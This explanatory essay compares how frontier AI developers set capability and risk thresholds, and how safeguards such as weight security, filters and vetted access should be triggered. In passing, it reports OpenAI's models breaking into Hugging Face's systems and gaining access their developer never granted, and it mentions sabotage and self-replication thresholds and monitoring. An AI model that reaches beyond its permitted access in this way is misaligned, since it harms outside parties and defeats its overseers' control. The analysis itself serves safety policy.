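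The argument is stronger if the model is stolen, because a thief who copies the weights can run it as often as their computers allow, without filters or monitoring, and can train it further. A 2 percent success rate would hardly hinder a thief who can test the results.

A model's first success at a task may have no practical use. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, according to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". The company no longer thought that abilities at that level needed the stronger safeguards, so reaching the checkpoint would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation.

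Acting early can also use computing power and delay work. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until they met stricter security rules. Safety research also had to move to the new systems, although OpenAI moved it first. Some of these burdens resulted from the Hugging Face break-in rather than from Astra's test results.

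Filters also burden ordinary users. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, it will block about a thousand legitimate requests for every malicious one it could stop. This is a good reason not to put strict filters on a whole subject after a model succeeds once. It is a much weaker objection to protecting the weights, because most users would never notice that protection.

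### Waiting for dependable success

A reliability trigger better reflects what most people could do with a model. A gang that can't tell a good exploit from a bad one gains little until the model usually produces good ones. A published success rate would also let outsiders check whether a company had followed its own rule.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The paper found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept its word.

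Critics can fairly ask why a cut-off should be 50 percent rather than 40. One answer is to calculate it from the number of tries an attacker could make. If *k* is the number of independent tries and *a* is the acceptable chance of at least one success, then:

highest acceptable success rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*k*)

If *a* is 5 percent, the highest acceptable success rate is 5 percent for an attacker who gets one try, about 0.1 percent for one who gets fifty, and about 0.005 percent for one who gets a thousand. For an attacker with many tries, a reliability threshold therefore becomes almost the same as an existence threshold. It also becomes hard to test, since testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 0.1 percent. Somebody also still has to choose *a*, which is a value judgment.

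A more serious problem is that users can push a model over the threshold after its release. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of attempts falls well short of a 50 percent threshold. With four independent attempts and a way to recognise a success, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. Stelling and colleagues note that better software around a model may call for new safeguards even if the model stays the same.

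A safety margin helps only if it is large enough. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be.

### Waiting until people can get it

It seems wasteful to guard against criminals who have no way to use a capability. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It was concerned that large numbers of people might get unguarded help with known weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model would not change the risk much. The argument works if a thief keeps the model private, but a thief who publishes the weights gives everyone access.

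The main weakness of an accessibility trigger is that it can come too late for a company to start building its defences. Theft, a leak or an open release can extend access to a model from a few hundred vetted users to anyone with a suitable computer in a day.

The trigger can also be circular, because the developer's own safeguards can affect the model's rating. A company might add a filter, find that few people can now reach the dangerous ability, and rate the model as low risk. If a low rating means no filter is required, the company may remove it and bring the danger back. Developers can avoid this by rating the model without its safeguards, then assessing separately whether the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

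Access matters differently when the danger comes from the model itself. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage because a company relies on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets. The developer controls this kind of access too, but here removing it reduces the danger as well as the rating. However, a model may gain access that its developer didn't grant, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

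### Setting the limit on risk itself

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

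Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose its risk limit, map the steps from the model to the harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It would then test each model for that capability, which is easier than estimating each model's risk. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

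A simplified calculation shows how this could work for weapons. The company keeps the expected number of additional attacks below its limit:

*N* × *s* × *d* ≤ *R*

Here *N* is the number of groups that try each year, *s* is the share that get past the safeguards, *d* is how much the model raises each group's chance of success, and *R* is the limit on additional successful attacks per year. Suppose the limit is 0.01, or one additional attack per century, and ten groups try each year. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the model may raise a group's chance of success by up to one percentage point. If the company publishes the weights, the safeguards no longer stop any of the groups, and the maximum falls to a tenth of a point. The same risk limit therefore gives a capability threshold ten times stricter for an open release.

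Stating the risk limit first makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results. It also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently, and avoids committing the company to particular safeguards that may turn out to be wrong. Companies that don't state a limit still have one, because their choice of safeguards implies how much risk they accept, but outsiders can't easily examine it. All twelve companies reviewed by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance.

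The usual objection is that nobody can estimate AI risk well enough to bind a company to the result. In the weapons example, the company might know each factor only to within a factor of ten. There might be 3 to 30 groups, of which 1 to 10 percent get past the safeguards, and the model might raise their chances by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The expected number of additional attacks per year is then between 0.00003 and 0.03, a thousandfold range that includes the limit of 0.01.

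Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They write that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A company that wants to release its model could then favour the lower end of that range. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may reward artificially low estimates.

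Capability thresholds don't avoid this uncertainty, because whoever sets one has to judge how dangerous the ability would be. A rule can still bind a company when the range of estimates is wide, if it specifies which end counts. Raman and colleagues recommend adequate margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution. If the upper end counted, the company in the example would have to improve its safeguards until no more than about 3 percent of groups could get past them, or find better evidence that the risk is lower. But that rule could block a model whose true risk was hundreds of times below the limit.

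Two limits might work better than one. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Similar limits for AI could settle the clear cases and leave the rest to judgment. But the nuclear limits are only a factor of 100 apart, so an estimate with a thousandfold range could not fit between them. For now, this supports Koessler and colleagues' conclusion that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

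Risk thresholds also raise the question of who should set the limit, since the people who might be harmed are mostly not the company's customers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate option, while Raman and colleagues want companies, governments and the public to deliberate together. Raman and colleagues also include harms such as large-scale discrimination, which depend much more on how widely people use a system than on whether it has a rare, dangerous ability.

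### Why Anthropic turned to risk reports

Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, after using capability thresholds for almost two and a half years. It said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had crossed them. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company hoped, as policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

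Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards its later thresholds would require. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its rule by defining easier safeguards, but thought this would undermine the rule's purpose. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

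Williams and Freund point out that if crossing a threshold leads to very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it. A risk threshold with the same consequences would create the same incentive.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, who might misuse them or how they might cause harm on their own, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The policy still includes the thresholds, but the strictest safeguards attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to a less strict set regardless of what its competitors do.

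A report like this can cover access, safeguards and changing threats, which a capability score leaves out. But it doesn't oblige the company to act on its findings. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could publish a report concluding that risk is unacceptably high and still justify releasing a model. They add that this would attract less scrutiny than breaking a commitment to pause. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Williams and Freund still prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a commitment it would not keep.

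The reports also depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgment. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that oversees the company requests it. The reports may also become outdated. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

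The thresholds were still not easy to apply after Anthropic restructured the policy. In July 2026, Anthropic changed the AI research threshold again, in the policy's fourth amendment since February. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. The doubling is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to progress.

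The second condition would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but other sources of progress slowed and the overall pace stayed the same. METR's estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times therefore doesn't directly measure how close the company is to this threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

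### Matching safeguards to triggers

No single trigger suits every safeguard, because safeguards differ in what they cost and what they prevent. A safeguard is worth using if:

*P* × *L* > *C*

A safeguard is worth using if *P* > *C*/*L*, where *P* is the probability that the danger is real, *C* is the cost of the safeguard, and *L* is the harm it would prevent if the danger is real. If the safeguard costs 1 percent as much as that harm, the danger needs to be more than 1 percent likely. If it costs half as much as the harm, the probability needs to be above 50 percent. Waiting for better evidence can make sense if the developer can still add the safeguard later, but not if the harm would be irreversible by then.

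The table applies this reasoning to five decisions. "Proposed" marks pairings that Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed or used, and "inference" marks conclusions drawn here from the arguments above.

| Safeguard or decision | Main dimension | When it should apply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Existence | As soon as the developer can't rule out the ability | Proposed: Anthropic links security to its weapons and AI research thresholds. Inference: one success is enough |
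| Limits on internal use | Existence, and what the model itself can access | During training, before staff rely on the model | Proposed: OpenAI for Astra, and Anthropic for sabotage |
| Misuse filters | Accessibility, with reliability deciding how strict they are | Before the public can use the model | Proposed: Anthropic uses filters against help with weapons. Inference: the role of reliability |
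| Vetted access | Accessibility | When filters would block work that defenders or scientists need | Proposed: Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters. Inference: the timing |
| Open release | Existence, with a margin for later improvement | Only if the ability is rare enough to be safe with unlimited tries, or adds little to existing risk | Inference |

The protection a model's weights need depends on who would want to steal them. For models that could help with known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft. For models that could help with novel weapons or automate AI research, it recommends security that could resist well-resourced attackers, including some states, but it doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

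Limits on internal use can't depend on capability tests alone, because a model may behave in ways the tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when a limited group of staff used it. The company paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and restored limited access. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that apply even to a developer's chief executive, since someone with full access could misuse the model without stealing it.

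Filters and vetting are easier to adjust. A developer can start with a broad filter, relax it where the model proves unreliable or the requests prove harmless, and tighten it if users find a better method. Vetting lets the developer keep strict filters for the public without denying the model to people who defend networks or study diseases. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required intensive red-teaming for general access, but access controls and monitoring for trusted users.

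After an open release, the developer can no longer make any of these adjustments. Anyone can use the model, and its reliability depends on how well other people train it and how many tries they make. A low success rate on the day of release is therefore not enough. The developer should also test versions with extra training and better tools, and set an acceptable rate that accounts for the thousands of tries a determined user could make. For some abilities, no affordable test could meet this standard. The main exception is a model that adds little to what people can already download.
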